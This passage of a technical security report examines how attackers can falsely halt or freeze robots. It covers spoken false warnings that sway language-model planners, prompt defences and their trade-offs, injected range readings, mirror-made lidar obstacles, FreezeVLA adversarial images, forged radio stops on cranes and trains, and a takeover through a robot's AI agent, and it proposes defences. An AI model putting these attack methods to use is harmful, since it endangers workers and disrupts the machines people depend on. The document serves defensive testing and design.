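To confirm the hypothesis, researchers would have to keep the words the same and change only their apparent source. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026) reports a similar test with news claims. Gemini Pro accepted 64 per cent of claims after one report, 61 per cent after three identical copies and all of them after three differently worded reports. When a note described those three reports as rewrites of one story, acceptance fell to 36 per cent. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) likewise finds that most models strongly discount exact repetition, and that a message's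 claimed source affects how much weight they give it, even when the source is unverified.

In a robot version, the transcript would contain three fixed warnings and attribute them either to three workers or to one loudspeaker. If the robot stops because the warnings corroborate each other, attributing them to the loudspeaker should lower the stop rate towards that for a single warning. If varied warnings only give the attacker more chances to trigger a stop, the attribution should make little difference. The test also needs a single warning with each attribution, because mentioning a loudspeaker could make the model less likely to act on any warning. In the news study, a note saying that three copies came from one source made Gemini Pro reject every claim, including true ones.

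### Longer conversations and a model without safety training

Steinberg and Gal also ran four-turn conversations, in which the model could see its earlier replies. With the ordinary prompt, the attack halted the robot on 87.0 per cent of the attacked turns with Qwen, 78.2 with InternVL, 63.0 with Gemini and 24.2 with GPT-5 Nano. They report that the attack was three to four times as effective in conversations as in single turns, citing single-turn rates of 28.2 per cent for Qwen and 17.6 per cent for InternVL.

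That comparison depends on the phrases used. The five strongest phrases halted Qwen in 84.0 per cent of single-turn trials, so the 28.2 per cent figure must include weaker phrases. If the longer conversations used mainly strong phrases, the wording could explain most of Qwen's increase. Even so, the models did not learn to ignore the warnings within four turns. Steinberg and Gal suggest that a model's earlier talk of safety may prime it to stop again.

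Steinberg and Gal next tested whether safety training causes the problem, using a version of Qwen whose trained weights had been edited to remove its safety behaviour. It stopped in 14.5 per cent of attacked trials, against 13.8 per cent for the normal version. They conclude that the weakness comes from the model's general tendency to follow instructions. However, the evidence covers only one model, and the editing technique comes from research on how models refuse requests. Refusing a harmful request is different from reacting to a shouted warning, so the edit may not have removed a tendency to stop for alarms that Qwen learned in safety training.

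Removing the safety behaviour does not work as a defence. The edited model interrupted its task in 65 to 95 per cent of trials even when there was no attack, and the rate at which it responded to genuine hazards fell from 1.6 per cent to zero.

### When the robot stalls instead of stopping

A robot that ignores an order to freeze may still stop working. It can call a person over or spend its turn acknowledging the message. Steinberg and Gal count these responses together with hard stops in the disruption rate, the share of trials in which the robot does anything that interrupts its task. Some models also do this when nobody is attacking, so the effect of the attack is the net disruption:

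net disruption = disruption rate under attack − disruption rate without an attack.

The table shows how the seven prompts performed against the five strongest phrases, in per cent. The averages cover all four models.

| Rule in the prompt | Hard stops, average | Disruption, average | Hard stops, Qwen | Disruption, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary prompt) | 67.6 | 72.1 | 84.0 | 96.0 |
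| Obey only a registered voice | 57.8 | 69.5 | 94.0 | 100.0 |
| Check the warning against the camera image | 30.6 | 49.7 | 28.0 | 86.0 |
| Slow down and alert the operator | 24.2 | 53.0 | 45.0 | 100.0 |
| Reason through a checklist first | 22.0 | 42.3 | 28.0 | 100.0 |
| Distrust all audio | 11.7 | 40.9 | 10.0 | 98.0 |
| Wait for three warnings in five seconds | 9.1 | 40.9 | 6.0 | 87.0 |

With the prompt to distrust audio, Qwen's hard stops fell from 84 to 10 per cent, but its disruption rate rose from 96 to 98 per cent. In 88 per cent of attacked trials the model acknowledged the warning, sometimes adding that it would not act on it, which used up a turn without doing any work. Steinberg and Gal conclude that defences change the form of the disruption without preventing it.

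That describes Qwen better than the other models. Distrusting audio cut Gemini's disruption from 77 to 5 per cent, and waiting for three warnings cut GPT-5 Nano's from 70.4 to 5.4 per cent. But some rules made matters worse. Prompting InternVL to check warnings against the image raised its hard stops from 45 to 71 per cent.

The net figure for Qwen is also hard to reconcile with the other reported results. Steinberg and Gal report a net disruption of 31.5 percentage points with the prompt that distrusts audio. Since the disruption rate under attack was 98.0 per cent, this implies a rate of 66.5 per cent without an attack. But they also state that Qwen acknowledged a message in 5 to 25 per cent of trials without an attack, depending on the prompt. Alerts and stops could in principle account for the other 41 points or more. However, Qwen's stops and acknowledgements under attack add up to 98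 per cent, which leaves no room for alerts, so it is hard to see why it would raise so many when nothing was wrong.

If the 66.5 per cent figure is right, this prompt makes Qwen stall in about two out of three trials with no attacker present, and the robot would be unusable. If the true rate is 25 per cent or less, the attack raises the stall rate by at least 73 percentage points.

The disruption rate also counts a brief reply and a complete halt the same. Suppose a false stop delays the robot by 60 seconds and an acknowledgement delays it by three. Each strong warning would then delay Qwen by about 51 seconds on average with the ordinary prompt, but only about nine with the prompt that tells it to distrust audio, even though the disruption rate is slightly higher with the second prompt. A loudspeaker that repeated the warning before every decision could still bring the robot close to a standstill.

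Disruption is sometimes the correct response. The prompt to slow down and alert the operator produces many alerts because the developer asked for them. On one audio route, a gas-leak warning caused a hard stop in 5.0 per cent of trials and disruption in 59.0 per cent. Calling someone would be sensible if the leak were real. Testers should report stops, alerts and acknowledgements separately, along with the working time lost to each.

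### What the prompts do to real warnings

A defence against false alarms also has to let real ones through. Steinberg and Gal measured the genuine-hazard response, the share of real warnings on which the robot still acts once a defence is in place. The prompt telling models to distrust audio, which had protected Gemini well from false alarms, reduced this share to below 7 per cent in all four models, and to 0.6 per cent in GPT-5 Nano.

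Before the prompt was added, a single spoken hazard description halted the models in only 5.2 per cent of trials in the experiment with mixed pairs. The prompt therefore removed a response that was already weak, at least as measured by halting.

A better prompt is unlikely to help the model tell real alarms from false ones. A worker shouting that the motor is on fire produces the same transcript as a recording of those words. If the rest of the input is also the same, a rule in the prompt can make the model more or less likely to stop, but the effect will be the same for the worker and the recording.

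Checking the warning against the image works only for hazards the camera can see. The model cannot apply a rule about registered voices, because a transcript does not contain the sound of a voice. Steinberg and Gal recommend checking the speaker before the text reaches the model, or using a separate classifier, but they tested neither.

Having the robot wait for three warnings before stopping looks best in the table, but it could be dangerous in an aisle because a person with a trapped hand may shout only once. An attacker can also get around the rule by playing three warnings.

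Under the cost rule, a false stop is far less serious than a missed one, so discarding more than 93 per cent of real warnings to prevent false alarms makes little sense. The trade-off changes if the robot has another way to hear people and something else acts on what they say, because the planner can then safely ignore speech.

### The planner as a stop button

The trials in which the attack failed also show that the planner would often miss a real call to stop from someone in the robot's path. With the ordinary prompt, the strongest phrases and a perfect transcript, the models failed to halt in about a third of trials on average, and in 55 per cent with InternVL.

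The word "stop" on its own, which people are most likely to shout, did much worse, halting the robot in 10.4 per cent of the study's pooled trials and 16.1 per cent of trials on one audio route. On that route, a report of a hand caught in the mechanism caused a hard stop in 4.0 per cent of trials, and a report of a child in danger did so in 2.6 per cent.

These rates are not fair estimates for an ordinary robot, because the pool includes prompts that tell the model to doubt or ignore audio. But even if each of the seven prompts had an equal share of the trials and every halt came from the ordinary prompt, the model would have obeyed a bare "stop" only about 73 per cent of the time under that prompt.

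The pictures may also have affected the outcome, since a model has some reason to doubt a report of an accident if the camera shows an ordinary kitchen. But a worker behind the warehouse robot would not appear in its picture either, and should not have to persuade the robot that the danger is real. These missed stops are a stronger reason than the false stops to handle stop commands outside the planner.

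### Fabricated obstacles

An attacker can also halt a robot with false sensor readings. In *RIPA*, Dorzhiev (2026) studied a robot whose software divides 360 laser range readings into eight directions. The software describes each direction as clear or close in a sentence or two, and inserts the description into a language model's system prompt. The model then chooses whether to drive forward, turn or stop.

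Dorzhiev fed this software false readings ten times a second. When the readings showed obstacles in all eight directions, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a language model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, chose to stop in 30 of 30 runs. It also chose to stop in all 30 runs when every direction except straight ahead appeared blocked, although the robot could have driven forward. When only the front appeared blocked, the model chose to turn left every time.

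These perfect scores are less impressive than they look. A robot that believes it is surrounded ought to stop, and Dorzhiev notes that complete success should be expected when the model has no other information. The runs for each pattern also repeated the same input with the model's randomness set to zero, so they amount to little more than one test per pattern. The stop with a clear path ahead is more informative. It suggests that the model gave more weight to how many directions were blocked than to whether the one it needed was clear.

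The attacker must be able to publish messages on the robot's internal network. ROS 2 lets any program on the same network do this unless the owner turns on authentication. With that access, the attacker could send movement commands directly and take over the robot, as Dorzhiev acknowledges. False readings are stealthier, because the log shows a robot that stopped for an obstacle. The experiment ran entirely in software, without a live scanner feed from even a simulated robot.

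Dorzhiev also built a filter for malicious text, and disguised attacks got past it in 10.2 per cent of 570 trials. The filter does not inspect the range readings, which enter the prompt by another route. A separate audio test suggests that poor transcription may offer little protection. Whisper's transcript of one spoken instruction had a word error rate of 91.7 per cent, but DeepSeek still followed the instruction in 29 of 30 runs. That instruction sent the robot to the wrong place rather than halting it, so a garbled alarm may not work as well.

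An attacker can use a mirror to create a false obstacle without any network access. A laser scanner measures how long its light takes to return and calculates distance as if the light had travelled in a straight line. If a mirror 2 metres away reflects the beam onto a shelf 3 metres from the mirror, the scanner records an obstacle 5 metres away, behind the mirror. If the mirror is at a corner, that point could lie in the aisle the robot is about to enter.

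In *Seeing is Deceiving*, Yahia, Alla and colleagues (2025) used mirrors to create a false obstacle for a real car running Autoware, an open-source driving system, at 8 kilometres per hour. The mirrors cost about 60 US dollars. With six mirrors, the software classified the reflection as a vehicle with 74 per cent confidence, and the car stopped in every successful attack. When the mirrors were set at a shallow angle, the car braked violently because the false obstacle appeared only a few metres away. Mirrors in another position hid a real traffic cone from the car's map, which could cause the car to fail to stop for it.

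No language model took part in the decision to brake, so removing the planner from the stop channel would not prevent this attack, but a physical check might. *MirrorGuard* (Bouferroum, Alla and colleagues, 2026) filters out readings that are unusually dim and appear to come from behind a large flat surface. Light that travels to an object and back by way of a mirror strikes the mirror twice, so a mirror that reflects 90 per cent of the light returns only 81 per cent. On nine recordings of the real attack, the filter removed 96.31 per cent of the false vehicle's readings and kept 99.99 per cent of the others.

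There were 22.9 million other readings, so the filter still deleted about 2,000 that were not part of the false vehicle. A tester would want to know whether any of them could have come from a person. Even so, the filter preserves real obstacles far better than any of the prompts preserve real warnings, because reflected light carries evidence of the path it took, whereas a transcript has no comparable evidence of who spoke.

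### Images that freeze a robot

An attacker can also try to make a vision-language-action model produce no movement. *FreezeVLA* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) does this by slightly changing the camera images. The model outputs movements as a series of codes, one of which means "finished" or "do nothing", and the attack makes that code the most likely output.

The attacker does not know what the user will ask the robot to do, so the image has to work with many instructions. If *x* is the original image, *x*′ the altered one and *p* an instruction, the attacker looks for

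min over *x*′, max over *p*, of −log *P*(freeze | *x*′, *p*), subject to ‖*x*′ − *x*‖ ≤ *ε*.

The calculation starts with 20 instructions. It replaces words with synonyms to find the versions least likely to make the model freeze, then adjusts the image until the model freezes on those too, and repeats the process. The limit *ε* was 4 steps on the 255-step scale of pixel brightness, so the change to the image is hard to notice.

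Wang and colleagues tested three models on four sets of simulated tasks with instructions they had not used to compute the image. The table gives the average attack success rate in per cent.

| Change to the image | SpatialVLA | OpenVLA | π₀ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 0.0 | 8.3 | 0.0 |
| Computed for one instruction | 20.1 | 17.0 | 2.5 |
| Computed for 20 varied instructions | 70.1 | 93.4 | 49.1 |
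| The same, with synonym search | 73.3 | 95.4 | 59.8 |

The full method averaged 76.2 per cent. Most of the gain came from using many instructions, and the synonym search made a large difference only for π₀. On SpatialVLA, the attack almost never worked when the limit was one step of brightness, but it succeeded more than 95 per cent of the time when the limit was eight.

The attacker needed full access to the model's internals and changed the digital image directly. Wang and colleagues did not test the attack with a printed picture or on a real robot, where shadows and camera noise would keep changing the image. They argue, however, that a frozen robot keeps its camera still, which helps the attack last. If the arm were on a moving base, the camera would not be still until the base had stopped too.

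A frozen robot can be more dangerous than one that has stopped properly. Wang and colleagues point out that people may mistake the freeze for standby or a finished task. Someone could then reach under the warehouse robot's arm while its motors still have power. If a shadow changed the image enough to break the attack, the arm could resume without anyone pressing start, because the software had never registered a stop. A robot that does not move for longer than its task allows should enter a monitored halt that requires a deliberate restart.

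### Running the test in the aisle

Testers need to play the false alarms through a loudspeaker near the finished robot, so that the test includes its microphone and speech recogniser. They should compare four conditions: ordinary conversation at the same volume, one warning, the same warning repeated, and several different warnings. Conversation is a better baseline than silence because some planners stall in response to any speech. Subtracting the disruption rate for conversation from the rate for each warning condition isolates the effect of the warnings.

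The same series should include real people saying the same words, with some of the hazards they describe staged in view and others out of view. These tests need the same safety precautions as those with crafted sound. If a new prompt or filter reduces the robot's response to the recording and the person equally, it has only made the robot less responsive to spoken warnings in general.

For the obstacle test, testers can place a mirror at an aisle corner, then replay recorded scanner data on an isolated test network. After each false stop, they should remove the cause and check that the robot stays halted if it is required to wait for a deliberate restart.

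Testers should vary the room, the speaker's position and the robot's task between trials. Running only a few trials can mislead. In Dorzhiev's study, DeepSeek followed one malicious text in five runs out of five, but the rate over 100 runs was 61 per cent. In 15 of the 39 failures, the software had stopped waiting for a slow reply, so testers should check why an attack failed before concluding that the model resisted it.

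## Checking radio and network stop signals

Unlike a transcript of speech, a radio or network message can carry proof of who sent it, but many receivers don't check for it. Researchers have demonstrated the consequences on cranes, a surgical robot and a robot dog. All the cases below in which someone forged a stop signal outside a test happened on railways.

### Sender, integrity and freshness

Before a receiver acts on a message, it has to check that an authorised handset sent it, that nobody altered it on the way, and that it is not a replay of an old message. An error-detecting code cannot prove any of this, because a forger can calculate it too. A fixed pairing code, which keeps a receiver from responding to other handsets nearby, adds little protection. The handset broadcasts the code with every command, so anyone listening can copy it.

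A secret key solves the first two problems. The handset and the receiver share a key *k*, and the handset attaches to each command *m* a tag

*t* = MAC*ₖ*(*m*).

A message authentication code (MAC) is a function that is easy to calculate with the key and impractical to calculate without it. The sender attaches the result, called a tag, to the message, and the receiver does the same calculation and compares the two tags. Someone without the key has to guess, and a guess at a 32-bit tag succeeds about once in four billion attempts.

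An attacker can still pass this check by recording a genuine message and sending it again, because the recording contains the right tag. This is called a replay attack. A replayed stop halts the robot for no reason, a replayed start can override a stop, and a replayed heartbeat can keep the robot running after the real handset has stopped transmitting.

To detect replays, the handset can number its messages and include the number *n* in the tag:

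*t* = MAC*ₖ*(*n*, *m*).

The receiver accepts a message only if *n* is higher than the last number it accepted. It must keep that number when its battery is changed, or recordings of old messages will work again. An attacker can also block a message and keep a copy. Because the receiver never got the original, the copy stays valid until a later message gets through. A start command blocked before lunch could then set the robot moving after lunch.

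The receiver can close this gap by regularly sending a random number, called a challenge, which the handset must include in its next tag. An old message contains an old challenge, so the receiver can reject it. If the receiver sends a new challenge several times a second, the handset always has a recent one and can send a stop without waiting. This requires a two-way radio link.

| Protection | What the receiver rejects | What it still accepts |
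|---|---|---|
| Error-detecting code | Messages damaged by noise | Any message in the right format |
| Fixed pairing code | Messages from neighbouring handsets | Messages with a copied code |
| Tag on the command | Messages made or altered without the key | Recordings of genuine messages |
| Tag on the command and a counter | Messages it has already received | A blocked message delivered later |
| Tag on the command, a counter and a recent challenge | Late messages | Messages from a stolen handset or key |

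None of these protections prevents jamming, which is why silence has to mean "stop".

### Industrial remote controls

Operators of cranes and hoists have used radio handsets for decades. *A Security Analysis of Radio Remote Controllers for Industrial Applications* (Andersson, Balduzzi and colleagues, 2019), a study for the security company Trend Micro, tested controllers from seven makers. The controllers from all seven accepted replayed commands, although most car keys and garage door openers have protection against this. With permission, the researchers also tested working machines at construction sites, factories and transport businesses. They could switch every machine back on after its operator had pressed the emergency stop.

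The safety hardware worked throughout. When a receiver gets an emergency stop command, it opens two safety relays that cut the power. But none of the makers protected the stop or start command any better than an ordinary movement command, so an attacker could keep a crane out of service by repeatedly sending a recorded stop. Some handsets must be unlocked with a passcode, but the receiver gets no proof that anyone entered it, so an attacker with a different transmitter does not need it.

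One maker's receiver could pair with a new handset for four minutes after being switched on. Once it paired with an attacker's handset, it ignored every command from the operator's handset, which would include the stop command. The maker shipped its products with this pairing function turned off. Andersson and colleagues also forged valid heartbeats for one make of controller.

Product descriptions did not reliably reveal these weaknesses. According to one manual, pairing kept other radio equipment from activating any function, but the maker's product accepted replayed commands. Another product sent a code that changed with each message, as car keys do, but its receiver did not check the code.

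Some makers have since released security updates, at least one of them for the first time. Installing an update can mean climbing to the top of a crane to open the receiver. The researchers found one crane whose radio control nobody had touched since 2012. Newer handsets may well be more secure, but an owner who buys a used machine or fits an old handset to a new robot cannot assume so.

### Forged stops on railways

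In August 2023, people transmitted unauthorised "radio-stop" signals, which halt trains remotely, in several parts of Poland. According to TVN24's *Another series of train stoppages due to false alarms*, 25 passenger trains stopped in four regions on 29 August. Radio Gdańsk's *False emergency signals halt trains across Poland* (2023) reports that nearly 100 trains were stopped or delayed over the preceding weekend. The operator said that passengers were in no danger. According to Polskie Radio's *Polish police fires officer suspected of unauthorised stopping of trains* (2023), police detained two suspects and dismissed one of them, a serving officer.

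Some analysts objected to calling this a cyber-attack, because the perpetrators had reportedly only transmitted on the railway's own frequencies. For the same reason, it is a clear example of a stop channel with no effective check on the sender. One argument for leaving the channel open is that anyone who sees a blocked line should be able to stop an approaching train, but one signal can halt many trains at once.

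A later case in Taiwan suggests that keys would not necessarily have prevented the incidents, since someone who obtains a key can use it until the owner replaces it. On 5 April 2026, a forged alarm on the high-speed railway's encrypted radio system stopped four trains and disrupted traffic for 48 minutes. The Next Web reports that the suspect, a 23-year-old student, got past seven layers of verification, and that the railway had not changed its cryptographic keys in 19 years.

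The system logged the alarm as coming from a genuine terminal that was no longer in service, according to CNews' *Студент почти на час остановил движение скоростных поездов* (2026), a Russian report on the case. If so, the railway should have deleted that terminal from the list of valid senders. Robot owners need to do the same whenever they lose, sell or retire a handset.

Station staff received the alarm and told the drivers to brake, according to CPO Magazine. They later counted their radios and found none missing. Having a person relay the alarm did not prevent the false stop, because the staff had no quick way to tell that the alarm was false and were right to act on it. heise online's *Student stopped Taiwanese high-speed trains after hacking into radio system* instead describes the instruction to the drivers as automatic.

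In the United States, researchers found a similar weakness in freight trains before any known attack. Devices at the two ends of a train exchange brake commands by radio, and the receiver relies on an error-detecting code to check them. CISA's *End-of-Train and Head-of-Train Remote Linking Protocol* (2025), an advisory from the US cybersecurity agency, warns that a nearby attacker could send false commands that stop the train suddenly or cause its brakes to fail. The weakness is in a protocol that several makers use, including Siemens. Siemens says no software fix is planned, and the rail industry is working on new equipment. A robot owner who chooses a handset with a weak protocol may likewise have to replace the hardware.

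### A robot dog's remote cut-off

Some robot dogs from the Chinese company Unitree come with a remote control that cuts their power. In 2022 a hacker copied the remote's signal with a pocket-sized radio tool and used the copy to shut down a robot, according to Vice's *Hacker Finds Kill Switch for Submachine Gun–Wielding Robot Dog*. The hacker published the signal, which according to Vice should let other people shut down the company's robot dogs without first recording a remote's signal themselves. If that is right, the robots share a stop signal, and their receivers don't check whether a signal is new or a replayed recording.

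The evidence is a video in which a forged stop command makes a legged robot seize up and fall to the ground. The video shows only one robot, on an external power supply, so it does not establish how many models had the weakness or at what range the forged command worked.

Makers choose whether their robots share a stop signal. Boston Dynamics' Spot has separate cryptographic keys for each robot, according to *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (Sabouri, 2026), whereas Unitree's platforms have had credential weaknesses that affected whole fleets. With separate keys, an attacker who extracts the key from one robot can't use it to stop the others.

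### How a safety limit halted a surgical robot

The Raven II is a research robot with two surgical arms, which a surgeon controls from a console over a network. For safety, its software halts the whole robot if a command would move an arm too fast or out of its permitted area.

In *To Make a Robot Secure*, Bonaci, Herron and colleagues (2015) connected a second computer to the laboratory network and halted the robot with a single packet containing a command that broke the limit. By repeating the packet, they prevented anyone from resetting the robot properly and would have made an operation impossible.

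The safety limit worked correctly. An excessive command from the console suggests that the surgeon or the software has made a mistake, so halting is a sensible response. But the robot accepted valid packets without checking who had sent them, so anyone on the network could halt it by sending an excessive command. A stricter limit would have made the attack easier, since more commands would have triggered a halt.

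To cope with an unreliable network, the Raven ignored packets that arrived out of order. The attackers sent packets with higher sequence numbers than the surgeon's, so the robot discarded the surgeon's commands as out of date and obeyed the attackers. Under the same attack, a robot with this design would also discard a genuine stop command sent over the same link. A counter protects against replay only if an authentication tag prevents outsiders from choosing the number.

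Bonaci and colleagues recommend that robots on public networks authenticate every packet. The robot can then discard an outsider's packet before checking it against the safety limit, and still halt when the real console sends an excessive command. In their test, encrypting the traffic caused no noticeable increase in processor load and used about 3 megabytes of extra memory. They ran the test on a separate computer between the console and the robot, so a small controller might have more difficulty.

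They also propose software that raises an alarm when it detects two competing streams of commands, which would help staff find an intruder. But if the alarm halted the robot automatically, an attacker could trigger it to cause the same false stops as before.

Authentication does not stop an attacker from delaying messages. In other trials, the researchers delayed commands and feedback by up to 0.7 seconds, and three people who normally needed about 46 seconds to move some small blocks took five minutes on average. The packets were genuine and would have passed a check of sender and integrity. If a stop command arrived 0.7 seconds late, the warehouse robot moving at one metre per second would travel another 70 centimetres. The receiver therefore has to check the age of messages as well as their order.

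The paper does not say how often the researchers attempted the forced halt, and it describes the robot's acceptance of packets from any source as almost certainly an oversight that is easy to fix. So it does not show that surgical robots in hospitals have this flaw. The mechanism could still occur in any robot that halts automatically when it receives bad input. Designers should ask who can supply the input that triggers each such halt.

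### A safety controller that no longer stopped the robot

The Raven was too easy to halt. Zhu, Rass and colleagues (2021), in *An Introduction to Robot System Cybersecurity*, describe a demonstration with the opposite result, on a mobile robot that carries goods in factories. Its laser scanners reported to a separate safety controller, which cut power to the motors when an object was too close. Engineers normally recommend this arrangement because the stop does not depend on the robot's main software.

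However, the safety controller was a small computer connected to the robot's internal network. Default passwords and unseparated networks allowed an outsider to reach it over Wi-Fi and replace its program. With the program changed, the robot still detected obstacles but no longer stopped for them. The same access could make the emergency stop ineffective. These robots can carry up to 250 kilograms. The maker acknowledged the vulnerability and fixed it.

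The wired button on the warehouse robot has the same dependency. Both of its circuits lead to the safety controller, and an altered program in that controller could fail to act on them. The button is therefore safe from a network attacker only if nobody can change that program over the network.

A disabled stop is also harder to notice than a forged one. Staff see at once when a forged stop halts a robot, but a robot with a disabled stop can work normally for months, until someone presses the button. Regular tests of the button are therefore a security measure as well as a check for worn parts. The scanners have to be tested too, because an attacker could disable them and leave the button working.

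### Messages between the robot's programs

In ROS and its successor ROS 2, one program publishes messages on a named topic, such as camera images or speed commands, and any program that subscribes to the topic receives them. This makes it easy to replace a camera or add a planner, but by default the subscriber does not verify who published a message. An attacker who can fake range readings can therefore also publish a false stop or a false "all clear".

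Even without an attacker, this arrangement is unsuitable for a stop that is only a command to drive at zero speed, because the next command to drive at one metre per second replaces it. A stop has to put the motion controller into a halted state that ordinary speed commands cannot end.

*SoK*, a review of humanoid robot security (Surve, Shabtai and Elovici, 2025), found that roughly a third of its 89 selected papers dealt with ROS or with DDS, the messaging standard that ROS 2 normally uses. Researchers had shown that both were open to unauthorised commands. Attackers can sometimes send these commands from outside the building. *Security Landscape for Robotics* (Shah, 2019) describes an internet scan that found 15 exposed installations of the original ROS. Some were connected to simulators, but others appeared to be connected to real robots that a stranger could move.

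ROS 2 has optional security extensions that address much of this. The owner gives each program, or group of programs, a private key and a signed certificate. A signed permissions file lists the topics it may publish on and those it may read. Programs prove their identity when they connect, and can then encrypt and tag their messages. On the warehouse robot, the program that reads parcel labels would have no permission to publish stop or release commands, so an attacker who took over only that program could not send them.

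The owner has to turn the extensions on and choose strict enforcement. Under the more permissive setting, a program whose security files are missing starts without protection. Even with strict enforcement, the extensions have limits:

- They establish which program sent a message, but not whether it is true. If an attacker controls the laser scanner's program, it can publish false range readings like those in RIPA with a valid tag.
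- They do not guarantee delivery. An attacker may still be able to flood the network or crash the program that publishes the stop.
- They can block a genuine stop. If the certificate of the stop program has expired, other programs may refuse to connect to it, so the motion controller has to treat its absence as a stop.
- They cover only messages inside ROS 2. Sabouri points out that authentication at one layer does not automatically extend to the next. A program that receives unauthenticated radio commands and republishes them in ROS 2 gives forged stops a valid identity.

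### Taking over the main computer

All of these checks work only if the attacker does not control the computer that performs them. In 2025 two security researchers, Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre, disclosed a Bluetooth flaw that let an attacker take over Unitree robots. Their published demonstration only restarted the robot. According to IEEE RAS's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots*, Makris said that an attacker could also install hidden software, block later updates and use one robot to infect others.

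In 2019, Andersson and colleagues recommended replacing makers' private radio protocols with open standards such as Bluetooth Low Energy. That advice is still reasonable, but a standard radio link does not protect a robot if the maker's software accepts commands from strangers.

GCVE's *Unitree Go1 Robot Dog Backdoor Control Channel* (2025) describes an undocumented remote access service that gave complete control of an older robot dog to the manufacturer and anyone else with the right key. In their December 2025 conference talk *Skynet Starter Kit*, Qu, Xu and Xiao reported that a flaw in Unitree's cloud service let them take over any of the company's G1 humanoids connected to the internet.

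They also gained full control of a robot's computer by feeding instructions to its AI agent. If a planner can run commands on the computer, misleading text or speech might let an attacker influence its next decision and also switch off the program that listens for "stop".

An attacker with full control of the main computer can end the program that checks stop signals, change what it does or discard its output. Cryptographic keys don't prevent this, because the attacker can use any key the computer uses. A stop detector on the same computer also fails, however well it recognises speech. The attacker can also keep sending the motion controller the heartbeat signal that indicates normal operation. Stops still work only if they reach the motors by another route that the main computer can neither reprogram nor block.

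Unitree's remote cut-off shows that these properties are separate. According to Vice, its receiver sits on the board that distributes power from the battery, so it may well work even when an attacker controls the main computer. However, it accepted a copied signal. A better design would keep the receiver on that board and properly check who sent each signal and whether it is a replay.

The published accounts of these takeovers do not describe tests of the robots' stop functions, so any effect on stopping is inferred from the level of access each takeover gave. Surve and colleagues knew of no major, publicly documented cyberattack on a humanoid robot when they wrote their review.

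### Testing the warehouse robot's links

A tester can check most of these properties with the owner's handset, robot and network, without inventing an attack. Radio tests should take place in a shielded room so that they do not halt other machines. Tests in which the robot moves need a clear floor and a colleague ready to cut the power by a means that does not rely on the parts under test.

| Test | Result to require |
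|---|---|
| Repeat recorded stop, start and heartbeat messages from the owner's handset | The receiver rejects and records them |
| Do the same after the receiver has lost power | The receiver still rejects them |
| Use a handset from another robot of the same model, then one the owner has retired | The robot obeys neither |
| Delay genuine messages beyond the permitted age | The robot halts |
| Send a command that breaks a safety limit from a computer without a key | The robot discards it and continues working |
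| Remove the stop program's certificate | The robot halts or refuses to start |
| Freeze the main computer while the robot is moving, then press the button | The robot halts within its stated distance |
| Compare the safety controller's program with the approved copy | They match |

The test with a frozen computer is necessary but lenient, because a hijacked computer can still send movement commands and heartbeats. Testers should repeat it with a program on the main computer that keeps telling the robot to drive. They should also try to change the safety controller's program from that computer, using the maker's normal update tool. If the update succeeds without anyone touching the robot, an attacker who takes over the main computer may also be able to disable the stop button.

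## Building a stop path that resists all three attacks

The planner is the weakest place to decide whether a robot stops, because written notes, false warnings and a hijacked computer can all influence it. In a more resistant design, simpler parts outside the planner receive stop commands and hold the robot still, and only an authorised person can set it moving again. Researchers have tested several of these measures separately, mostly on small robot arms or in software, so the complete design is still a proposal.

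### Recognising "stop" outside the planner

VoiceGuard, built by Xiao and Cossovich, controls a small robot arm mounted on a wheelchair. The arm moves towards the user's body, the user may be unable to push it away, and caregivers often talk nearby.

Two detectors run continuously on a laptop. One listens for the wake phrase "Hey Rudi", which opens a connection to a language model in the cloud. The other listens for "stop" and "pause" and needs no wake phrase. When it detects either word, it signals the arm's controller directly, without using the network or a language model.

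Other requests take a longer route. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, which accepts audio directly, turns a request such as "bring the cup up so I can drink" into a form with fixed fields, including the object and its destination. An ordinary program treats the completed form as a proposal and applies five checks in order:

- The form has the right structure.
- The object and destination are present and unambiguous.
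- The arm has a trained skill for the task, and the task is authorised.
- The controller is ready, the camera can see the object, and no interruption is active.
- The step size, speed and reach are within set limits.

If the form passes, the program replaces it with a fixed instruction for the model that moves the arm. That model never receives the user's words, so someone talking nearby cannot give it a new instruction. The fourth check also makes the program reject new tasks after a "stop". The paper doesn't explain how an interruption ends, which an attacker would need to know to restart the arm.

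Over the 20 successful stops, the median delay from the end of the word to the last joint movement was 210 milliseconds. At that delay, if the word takes half a second to say, the arm keeps moving for about 0.7 seconds after the person starts to speak. Half of the stops took longer, and Xiao and Cossovich do not give the longest delay.

Laboratory members ran the tests without an attacker, and the paper gives no count of false stops. A loudspeaker playing "stop" would presumably halt the arm, because the detector does not check who is speaking.

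Sangchai and colleagues' UR3e arm also bypasses its planner, but its software has to poll an online service until the transcript is ready. A designer needs to bypass the planner to protect a stop from misleading text, and to recognise the word on the robot to protect it from a slow or broken connection.

A small detector's main disadvantage is its short word list. It would miss "keep away from me" or "stop" in a language it does not cover. The planner can therefore listen as well, as long as the robot does not depend on it to recognize a plain "stop".

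The detector should also run on its own small board with its own microphone, and connect to the safety controller's protective stop input. An attacker who takes over the main computer then cannot switch the detector off. The board can hold a circuit closed while it works, so a crash or power failure opens the circuit and pauses the robot. Even with this wiring, the voice command cannot replace the button.

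### Noticing when the robot cannot hear

A local detector can still miss a shout because of noise or sound crafted to interfere with it. VoiceGuard uses openWakeWord, a package that anyone can download, so an attacker could study how such detectors work before approaching the robot.

Regularly testing whether the robot can detect "stop" could reveal many of these failures. The software would mix a recorded "stop", as loud as a shout from eight metres away, into a copy of the live microphone signal and give it to a second copy of the detector, so nobody in the room would hear the test. If the second copy missed several recordings in a row, a real shout would probably fail too, so the robot should slow down or pause. As with a radio heartbeat, jamming the microphone would then cause a false stop instead of a missed one.

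This idea still needs testing against crafted sound. It would miss a short burst between two tests, and it would not detect a covered microphone, because the recording enters the signal after the microphone. The recordings would also need to include many voices, since some crafted sounds mute only women's voices or only men's.

The stop path could also use two different speech recognisers. The survey *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) lists defences that compare the transcripts of several recognisers, or compare the transcript of one segment with that of the whole recording. A disagreement suggests that someone has tampered with the sound.

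The robot should halt if either recogniser detects a stop command. If each recogniser independently misses one shout in ten, a robot following this rule misses 1 per cent of shouts, while one that waits for both to agree misses 19 per cent. Halting on either detection causes more false stops. It also helps less against crafted sound if the same sound affects both recognisers, so they should differ in design.

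The same survey describes AudioPure, which uses a generative model to remove disturbances from audio before recognition. This takes time and might remove a faint shout along with the attack. If a designer uses it, one detector should still receive the original audio.

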